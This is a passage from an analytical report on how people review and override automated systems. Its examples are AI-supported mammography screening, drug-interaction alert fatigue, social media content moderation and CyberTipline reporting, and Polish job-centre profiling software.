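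That explains how detection could have held steady, but it rose. The radiologists could see each risk score as they read, and the researchers hoped that knowing cancer was likely would help them miss fewer cancers, and that knowing it was unlikely would help them raise fewer false alarms. In effect, the score split one long queue in which cancer was rare into a large queue where it was very rare and a small one where it was fairly common. The AI's marks may also have drawn attention to small tumours. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which only one radiologist read each mammogram, and detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. Sorting mammograms between one and two readers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

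MASAI is weaker evidence that people find more when they have fewer files to review. The trial's sixteen radiologists each rolled a die before every session to decide which group's images to read, and nobody assigned any of them a lighter workload. Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved, rather than measuring it, at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 readings an hour.

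The radiologists also often overruled the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk, although they had been instructed to recall these women unless the alarm was plainly false. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 recalled from this group had cancer. These radiologists were doing more than approving the AI's output. They were mostly experienced, they were deciding about real patients, and they learned from the tests after each recall whether the suspicion had been right.

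Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false alarm rate as a sign that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias, but that rate reflects only commission errors. A radiologist who misses a cancer after skimming a mammogram because its score is 2 makes an omission error, and the missed cancer would appear among the interval cancers. The 2026 results make a large overall rise in such errors unlikely, but radiologists could still have missed some kinds of cancer more often. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the other group, 31 compared with 40, although this difference could be chance. Nobody ran the software on the other group's mammograms, so the trial can't show whether radiologists missed more of the low-scoring cancers than they would have without a score.

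Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on AI too much once they believe it is safe. Over the trial's 20 months of recruitment, the advantage in detection apparently grew, from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues tentatively attribute the increase to practice and growing trust. Trust helped here because the software was usually right about which mammograms were high-risk.

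### Showing the AI's answer before or after the doctor's own

One common proposal is to have people decide first and see the machine's answer afterwards. MASAI did this only partly. Its radiologists saw the risk score from the start but didn't see the marks on the image until they had finished reading it. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists could see the suggested category when they gave their rating.

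Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's result for longer, so its radiologists read the mammograms without knowing it. Any examination the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. This arrangement keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement, but the AI can still catch what they missed.

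It may also give up some of the benefit. When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, screening found only about 4% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from letting radiologists see the AI's information while reading. They also suggest the trials' different software as an explanation, and comparing the trials doesn't show how much each one mattered.

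People who have committed to an answer may also keep it even when the machine is right. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, call this self-anchoring. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical tasks, and found that among those reading MRI scans it was strong enough to undermine the AI's possible benefit. Sánchez describes a possible example from a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The researchers who ran the trial thought some doctors might have stuck with their first diagnosis, but did not test this.

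Whether to hide the machine's answer until the radiologist has decided depends on whether the machine more often corrects mistakes or causes them. If the machine is much better than the radiologist, seeing its answer first will probably do more good than harm. If the radiologist could catch the machine's errors alone, deciding first is safer. Recording the radiologist's first answer also lets an organisation count how often people switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* did. Deciding first saves no time on the first reading, but MASAI saved work by using fewer second readers, and each remaining reader could still be asked to decide first.

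### Ten seconds per image

The pathology experiment also tested the effect of time pressure. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that was accurate on only about half of the images. For half of the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test.

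After seeing the AI's figure, the experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates, both with and without the countdown. But those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it, probably because hurried experts gave the AI's figure more weight. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. With only 19 switches in each condition, though, large errors on a few images could account for much of the difference in average error.

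Across all images, experts had a lower average error with AI. Without a countdown, their average error was 13.6 points alone and 11.7 with AI. With a countdown, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with AI, so hurried experts with AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. The AI round always came second, so practice may explain a small part of the improvement.

The researchers acknowledge that a countdown differs from the usual pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of cases waiting. Giving people ten seconds for each of ten images reveals little about how they would read the four-hundredth image of the week. Someone with a long queue can also choose which cases to hurry through, and might spend less time on those the machine has marked as safe.

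AI may change how fast radiologists read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time two radiologists took to read an examination from 21 seconds to 13. The share of cancers they detected fell by 7%, while their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. The set contained a higher share of cancers than normal screening does, so these figures may not carry over to it. In MASAI, where AI reduced the number of readings, radiologists found more cancers. In the Nottingham experiment, reading slowed as the number of marks on an image rose, from a median of 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more.

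### When the software is switched off

A person can correct a machine only if she could have judged the case without it, and routine use may erode that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights adenomas on the screen clearly helps doctors find them while it is on. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

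In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

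Sánchez replies that other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. This is a serious objection to a comparison of two three-month periods. For example, once a centre has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may differ from the rest. The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but they did not randomly assign anyone to use AI or go without it.

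Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and so searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a loss of skill would take retraining to reverse. Three months of records can't show which happened.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test doctors without AI and track how often they override it, though nobody has yet shown that either measure prevents harm. The unaided tests would be more informative, because an override rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the doctor or the machine was right.

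## Doctors and repeated prescription warnings

The radiologists shown planted errors often followed the AI when they should have doubted it. By contrast, doctors who prescribe by computer mostly dismiss the software's warnings, often within seconds.

When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known dangers. It may warn that the drug interacts with one the patient already takes, that the record lists an allergy, or that the dose looks wrong. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the warnings at Johns Hopkins Bayview, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. They appeared when a doctor tried to sign orders, in a window that listed interactions, allergies and duplicate drugs in the same font and colour. The doctor could click "Override" to let the order through or "Erase Order" to delete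 it, but had to open a separate "Details" view to see how serious an interaction was. One order could raise as many as 18 warnings.

Some systems also ask the doctor to pick a reason for overriding a warning. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that many of the reasons commit the doctor to a later action, such as lowering the dose or ordering a test. The doctor then has to remember to do it, and her colleagues often can't see what she committed to.

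*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, excluding drug-interaction warnings. Staff closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. They took about two seconds when one click was enough and seven when they had to type or select a reply. Three seconds may be enough to recognise a familiar message, but hardly enough to read a new one and look something up.

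### Most overrides, right and wrong

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings, depending on the study. Two later reviews pooled results for drug interaction warnings alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an override rate of 90%, and O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found a rate of 79.8% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*.

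In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' charts to judge whether each override had been appropriate. According to Poly and colleagues, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy warnings and 0% to 95% for interaction warnings. These ranges are too wide for an average to mean much. The hospitals used different databases, and the reviewers used different criteria.

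Many of the warnings were poor. At one large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. About half of all the warnings concerned a single combination of blood thinners. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. If the pharmacists were right, a doctor who dismissed those warnings unread would have been wrong about one time in 30.

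Inappropriate overrides of prescription warnings can be dangerous. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, reviewers found actual or potential drug harm in 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

Warnings can also improve prescribing even when doctors dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, an October 2025 review of 69 studies, reports that almost all found some benefit to prescribing. In one recent example, a clinic system ran a warning about antibiotics for sinusitis in the background before displaying it. Once it was displayed, the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*.

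### More reminders, fewer accepted

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the volume of messages itself makes doctors ignore the software. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The software displayed reminders and drug warnings. Reminders usually appeared when someone opened a patient's record, and recommended care such as a vaccination or a diabetes test. Drug warnings concerned interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year.

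The researchers compared two explanations of alert fatigue. In the first, which they call cognitive overload, clinicians have too much information and too little time or attention to find what matters. This explanation predicts that they will accept fewer messages when they have more work, more complicated work, or more messages with no new information. In the second, desensitisation, people lose interest in a message because they have seen it before. This predicts that clinicians will accept a new reminder most often in its first months and less often afterwards.

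Clinicians accepted about a fifth of reminders. Their likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

The first of these effects is large enough that adding reminders could reduce the total number a doctor accepts. Suppose a doctor sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, her acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and she would accept 0.56 per visit. With a fifth, she would accept 0.49.

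However, that calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, and the reverse is also possible. A doctor who dismisses a reminder may get it again at the patient's next visit, so dismissing reminders could increase both the number she sees and the share that are repeats. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats. They may have been fatigued, or they may have already made up their minds about that patient. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with a simple overload account. Ancker and colleagues suspect that these clinicians' patients differed in some way the data did not capture.

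The number of patients and visits clinicians had in a year made no difference to how often they accepted warnings. This is mildly reassuring about high volume, but yearly totals are a crude measure of pressure, since a part-time doctor with packed days could have fewer visits than a full-time colleague with a comfortable schedule.

The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six is a small sample, and these clinicians had been dismissing thousands of similar messages a year, so they may have lost interest in reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to messages asking them to recruit patients for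 a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The drug warnings could not settle much. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall further.

### The response that takes least effort

A prescription warning interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug. Overriding it completes the order, while accepting it means finding an alternative and perhaps explaining the change to the patient, so a tired doctor tends to override it. If the software instead drafts the prescription and the doctor only has to sign it, disagreeing takes more work than accepting, and a tired doctor would tend to sign.

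A tired reviewer chooses the response that takes the least effort, whether that means overriding a warning or approving a recommendation. A 90% override rate is therefore poor evidence that doctors would reject a machine's treatment proposals when they should, and a 98% approval rate would be poor evidence that they trusted the machine. Knowing what a simple click does, and how much work each alternative takes, helps predict which way a tired reviewer will err.

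Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, offer some experimental support. They had 127 university students, who had never used prescribing software, enter 60 drug orders as quickly as possible. Warnings appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. All the students then entered 20 more orders with the same ten warnings. Students in the 10% group kept each warning open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups.

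Students spent no longer on later warnings when more of the earlier ones had been relevant, and no less time when fewer had been. Baysari and colleagues suggest that this was because nobody told the students whether their responses were right. Without that feedback, the students could not learn how reliable the warnings were, although they could see that overriding a warning let them finish the order. Students were also better at overriding irrelevant warnings than at cancelling mistaken orders, with odds of a correct response 4.5 times as high.

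But the students who read faster were no less accurate. All three groups responded correctly to between 86% and 91% of the warnings, so some of the time saved may have come from practice at reading them. The experiment also didn't vary effort separately from other factors. A cleaner test would use the same recommendations and change only which response takes more work.

Effort can't fully explain how doctors respond to warnings in hospitals either, because overriding a warning is often both the easiest response and the correct one. When a serious warning appears among trivial ones, overriding it is still easiest but no longer correct, and hospitals have tried to change what doctors do in these cases.

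### Ranking the warnings

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston spent two decades trimming its list of drug interactions and sorting them into three tiers. The software blocked the most dangerous combinations completely, so the doctor's easiest response to them was a safe one. For the middle tier, the doctor had to give a reason before going ahead. For the lowest tier, she saw a line of text that required no response.

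In 2015 the hospital switched to a commercial system with a much longer list. Every warning now interrupted the doctor, but none prevented her from placing the order, and she could dismiss a whole batch with one click and no explanation. The warnings also came later, when she signed the order instead of when she picked the drug. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before and after the change. It counted a warning as accepted if the doctor cancelled the new drug or stopped the old one, so a doctor who kept both and monitored the patient was counted as overriding the warning.

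| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting interaction warnings per 100 orders | about 2 | about 11 |
| Most severe warnings accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Medium-severity warnings accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| Warnings accepted for citalopram with omeprazole | 29.6% | 8.9% |

The 100% in the table only shows that the block worked, since doctors could not override it. The last row is more informative because it compares the same pair of drugs, an antidepressant and a stomach medicine, in both systems. Acceptance of that pair's warning fell by more than two-thirds, so the longer list of trivial interactions can't explain the whole decline.

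Nine months after the switch, the hospital hid the lowest tier unless a doctor asked to see it. This halved the number of interaction warnings, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. If the number of warnings had caused most of the decline, halving it should have helped more. The researchers think the loss of clearly different tiers mattered most. They also suggest that doctors who have stopped trusting warnings may not start again when there are fewer. Distrust doesn't always feel like fatigue. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a February 2026 interview study, said that users felt no fatigue because they did not rely on the alerts, which were not effective.

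*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) had already compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings at the hospital that ranked warnings by severity and 10% at the one that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the gap is close to the one at Brigham.

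Blocking an order also has risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a near-total block on combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. The block delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

### Switching warnings off

Johns Hopkins Bayview switched off all its intermediate-severity interaction warnings in January 2014. The share of orders that raised any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance of warnings rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. That small gain may have little to do with reduced fatigue, because the remaining interaction warnings were more serious and doctors would presumably have accepted a larger share of them anyway.

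The warnings that the hospital left unchanged are a better test of whether doctors had been overloaded. If they had been, they should have paid more attention to these warnings once the others disappeared. Among orders with a single warning, acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Doctors also accepted fewer interaction warnings, 175 compared with 398 before. The hospital had removed many useless warnings, and probably some useful ones too.

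Cutting warnings more selectively may work better. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (August 2025) found that 11 of one institution's 1,500 kinds of interrupting alert produced nearly half of all overrides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (October 2025) proposes letting doctors "snooze" a warning for a year, because doctors were more likely to accept a warning after a long gap between prescriptions.

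Some hospitals now use machine learning to decide which warnings to show. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a January 2026 collection of case studies, reports results from one such system, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced nearly 100 times fewer warnings than the old rules. Its warnings were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably per warning. If so, doctors changed far fewer prescriptions in total, and the benefit depends on whether the changes they stopped making were worthwhile.

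MedAware also finds problems that the usual rules miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 warnings, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample clinically valid.

An AI filter can also repeat the mistakes of tired doctors. Developers often train these systems on which warnings doctors overrode in the past, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) cautions that this may perpetuate poor decisions. If tired doctors habitually dismissed a serious warning, the filter could learn to hide it. The next doctor would then see no warning and make an omission error, and no override would be recorded.

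## Content moderators working through machine-flagged posts

Content moderators on social media mostly see posts that software has selected, and they check only some of its decisions, whereas doctors can see every warning they dismiss. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the European Union for breaking its rules, and software removed 81% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which is required by an EU law on online platforms.

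### From the flag to the audit

Software first looks for copies of material the company has already banned. A classifier, a program trained on past decisions, estimates how likely other posts are to break a rule. Meta's systems remove some posts on this basis and send others to moderators, along with posts that users have reported. Software puts the most urgent posts first, such as those about suicide or those spreading quickly.

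Moderators' workload depends largely on the cutoff score above which the machine sends a post to a person. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, lets a company estimate how many extra posts moderators would receive if it changed that cutoff. If the company lowers the cutoff without hiring more moderators, either the queue grows or each post gets less time.

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes two ways to save time. Software can group near-identical posts so that moderators don't have to judge each copy, though a mistake may then affect the whole group. It can also mark the part of a video that may break a rule, but moderators might then pay less attention to the rest, the same problem that marks on mammograms can cause.

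A moderator who finds a violation also has to mark which policy the post broke, so leaving a post up probably takes fewer steps. If tired people choose the easiest response, as doctors seem to with prescription warnings, tired moderators would leave up too many posts that break the rules. Meta audits random samples of decisions by both moderators and software. It also trains the software on moderators' decisions, so the next version can repeat mistakes that the audits miss.

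Companies can set quotas for this work, but Meta's report gives no quota, time per post or accuracy target for its moderators. A quota of 400 posts in an eight-hour shift, for example, would allow 72 seconds per post with no breaks, which is enough to check a spam link but not to watch a ten-minute video. Meta reports a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' notices of illegal content, but that includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each notice.

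### Rare violations and tired moderators

Violations are rare on Facebook as a whole. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates that nudity and sexual activity that broke its rules made up 0.07–0.08% of views in the second quarter of 2026. Violations are much more common in the moderators' queues, but the rate depends on who sent the flag. Moderators handled all the roughly 654,000 notices of illegal content that Facebook users in the EU submitted in the first half of 2025, and about 19% led to a removal or restriction. Among 401 notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved, 79% led to removal. The true share may be as low as 43%, because Meta left out 339 unsuccessful notices that it couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram.

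If moderators behave like baggage screeners, they will miss a larger share of the violations in the queue of posts flagged by ordinary users. Testing this would require putting the same posts in both queues without revealing who had flagged them. A test for the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during a long watch, would compare decisions on the same posts early and late in a shift. Neither kind of experiment seems to have been published for working moderators, although platforms have the queues and audit results to run both.

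*Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithms' suggestions, and other work suggesting that heavy workloads impair attention and judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposes having moderators decide in advance which kinds of post they will trust a model to judge. A few careful decisions about when to rely on the model would then replace thousands of quick decisions about individual posts.

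Moderators also disagree about what breaks the rules. Koshy and Choi (2024), in *Venire*, cite earlier findings that volunteer moderators on Reddit disagree at "modest, but concerning rates". A moderator may therefore score low on an audit because she was careless or only because she disagreed with the auditor. Their system, Venire, predicts which cases moderators will disagree on and sends those to several people.

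Fatigue is different from the distress of watching violence or child abuse. Checking thousands of spam links can make a moderator careless without upsetting her, while a single video can upset someone who isn't tired. Meta requires its contractors to provide psychological support, which may help with distress but doesn't shorten the queue. A lower quota gives moderators more time but doesn't make the images less disturbing. Distress may also cause errors, for example if a moderator looks away too soon. Comparing error rates for disturbing and harmless material at the same pace would help separate the effects of distress from those of fatigue, but only the companies have the records.

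### Accuracy of almost 100%

Platforms publish more about the accuracy of their software. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures that eight platforms reported for the EU in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision (the share of removals that were correct) of 96% and a recall (the detection rate) of 52%.

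These figures are compatible because nearly all posts are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules, and the software removes 52 of them along with two harmless posts. It classifies 99.95% of all posts correctly, even though it misses nearly half of the violations. A moderator's accuracy score could mislead in the same way if few posts in her queue broke the rules.

Recall is hard to measure because someone has to search for violations that nobody flagged. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. If TikTok used this share as its recall, the figure leaves out violations that both the software and the moderators missed. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, so it was probably measuring something else.

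*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) independently searched Reddit for violations and found that moderators had removed only about one in 20 violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Many of the rest had probably never reached a moderator, so these low rates are weak evidence of inattention.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a person made a moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X, formerly Twitter, reported to an EU database that it made practically all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared. They call this implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports, but classified none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

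Figures on human accuracy are even scarcer. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company in 2019 to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook gave a non-committal response.

### Appeals as a check

Appeals provide some of the missing evidence. The table gives Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 and what happened when users complained about them.

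| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Complaints | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
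| All, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

The success rates are approximate, because some complaints and restorations relate to earlier periods. Complaints about nudity, where software made most of the decisions, succeeded about three times as often as complaints about bullying, where people made most of them. Moderators may be more accurate than software, but whoever hears the appeal may also be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. It is also easier to show that a picture isn't pornographic than that a remark wasn't bullying.

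It is unclear what share of wrongful removals is corrected on appeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimated that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. If that rate had applied to Facebook in the EU earlier that year, about 2.4 million of the removals in the table would have been wrong, and appeals would have reversed at most a third of them. If instead 96% of the removals had been correct, the precision Facebook later reported for its software in the EU, about 950,000 would have been wrong, and appeals could have reversed most of them.

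Appeals are a weaker check on violations that stay up, because someone has to notice the post, report it and then appeal if Facebook leaves it up. Users made 1.9 million such appeals in the same six months, and about 10% led to removal.

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often platforms are wrong, since people who go that far probably have stronger cases than most. Some reversals also don't involve a judgement about the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), for example, covers default decisions, which the Centre makes when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content.

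### Reports of child abuse to the US CyberTipline

Some machine flags reach the police. Many online companies use software that compares uploads with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child abuse images. US law requires online companies to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. NCMEC tries to work out where each offence took place and passes the report to police there, who decide whether to investigate.

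NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, only about 170,000 of them from members of the public. NCMEC identified more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It traced 1.9 million reports to individual US states.

Researchers from the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups for a 2024 report on online child abuse reporting. They write in Lawfare that officers struggle to tell which reports to investigate first. Officers believed they were spending time on reports that mattered little and overlooking others that seemed minor but could have revealed ongoing abuse. More officers would help with the volume, but they couldn't recover details a company had left out. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting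 System* attributes the problem to low-quality reports from many platforms, NCMEC's slow adoption of new technology, and legal limits on what NCMEC and the police can do.

Nobody knows how many serious cases the police miss. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by Techdirt, it is unknown what share of reports would lead police to someone physically abusing a child if they fully investigated every one, though the people interviewed thought it was more than 5%. Even 5% of the reports traced to a US state in 2025 would be about 95,000.

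NCMEC labels a report "informational" if it lacks enough detail for police to act on, or if it concerns a widely shared image that companies have already reported many times. NCMEC's *Briefly* shows that informational reports made up about half of all reports in 2022 and 2023, but 22% (4.6 million) in 2024. NCMEC cautions that better reports were not the only reason for the fall. It still received more than 4.5 million informational reports in 2025.

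More than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to establish where the offence occurred. Amazon's AI division alone sent over 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in AI training data. Such reports can show that detection software is working, but these contained no information that could help police find an offender or victim. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

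Automation also helps the people who have to look at these files. NCMEC's analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, and its software now recognises copies of them. Only 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique, so recognising copies spares analysts many repeated viewings and leaves them more time for new material.

### Letting AI decide first

In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement". More advanced AI systems would take over decisions once they had consistently outperformed the existing methods in tests. People would still write the policies, check the systems' performance, make the most complex decisions, and have the final say when users appealed against losing an account.

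AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide, 87% of them automatically, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

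In Meta's early tests, one system found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company's later averages were 13% fewer mistakes than people and 10% more violations found. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports those averages alongside complaints that Meta employees made to the Guardian in November. The employees described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI that wrongly removed posts because it missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

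Both accounts could be right, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. Before the change, the share of automated removals on Facebook that the company later reversed ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Comparing those rates with later ones would help test the employees' claim, but a fall might mean only that smaller teams were granting fewer appeals.

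Meta's overall precision, the share of its removals that were correct, has changed little so far. It was about 90% in the third quarter of 2025, and around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision may not capture AI's whole effect, because AI could find more violations without becoming more precise. Meta credits language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that were of prohibited nudity from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026.

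AI is also starting to produce the measurements themselves. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes plans to use AI to help estimate how common violations are. AI is attractive for this because violations are rare and paying people to label enough posts is slow and expensive, as Manickavasagam (2026) explains in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. In Manickavasagam's system, a language model labels a daily sample of what users saw, and the developers check its labels against a reference set. Without such a check, a company that used similar models to remove posts and to count violations could miss the same posts both times and undercount violations.

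## Officials and insurance doctors who sign computer decisions on benefits

Wrongly losing a benefit can do more harm than wrongly losing a Facebook post, which the user can often appeal or post again. The person who loses the benefit may have no other income. Governments and insurers that use software for such decisions often let an official or a doctor change the result. Records from Poland, Michigan and the American insurer Cigna give some idea of how people use that power and how much it depends on time, paperwork and managers.

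### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A client counsellor interviewed each person and ticked standard answers to 16 questions. The software took eight more details, such as age and education, from existing records. It scored all this information and calculated a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, could get almost none of the usual help, and they had no right to appeal.

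Counsellors could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, which means many knew how but very rarely did it. Later research found a higher share of changed profiles, but still below 4%.

To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and a message reminded her that the system recorded every change. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), counsellors also lacked training and clear guidance on when to override the software. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

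Counsellors usually accepted the profile, which took no extra effort. The easiest response is also the most common one with drug warnings. But the counsellors had to worry about what their managers would think, so effort may explain only part of the low override rate.

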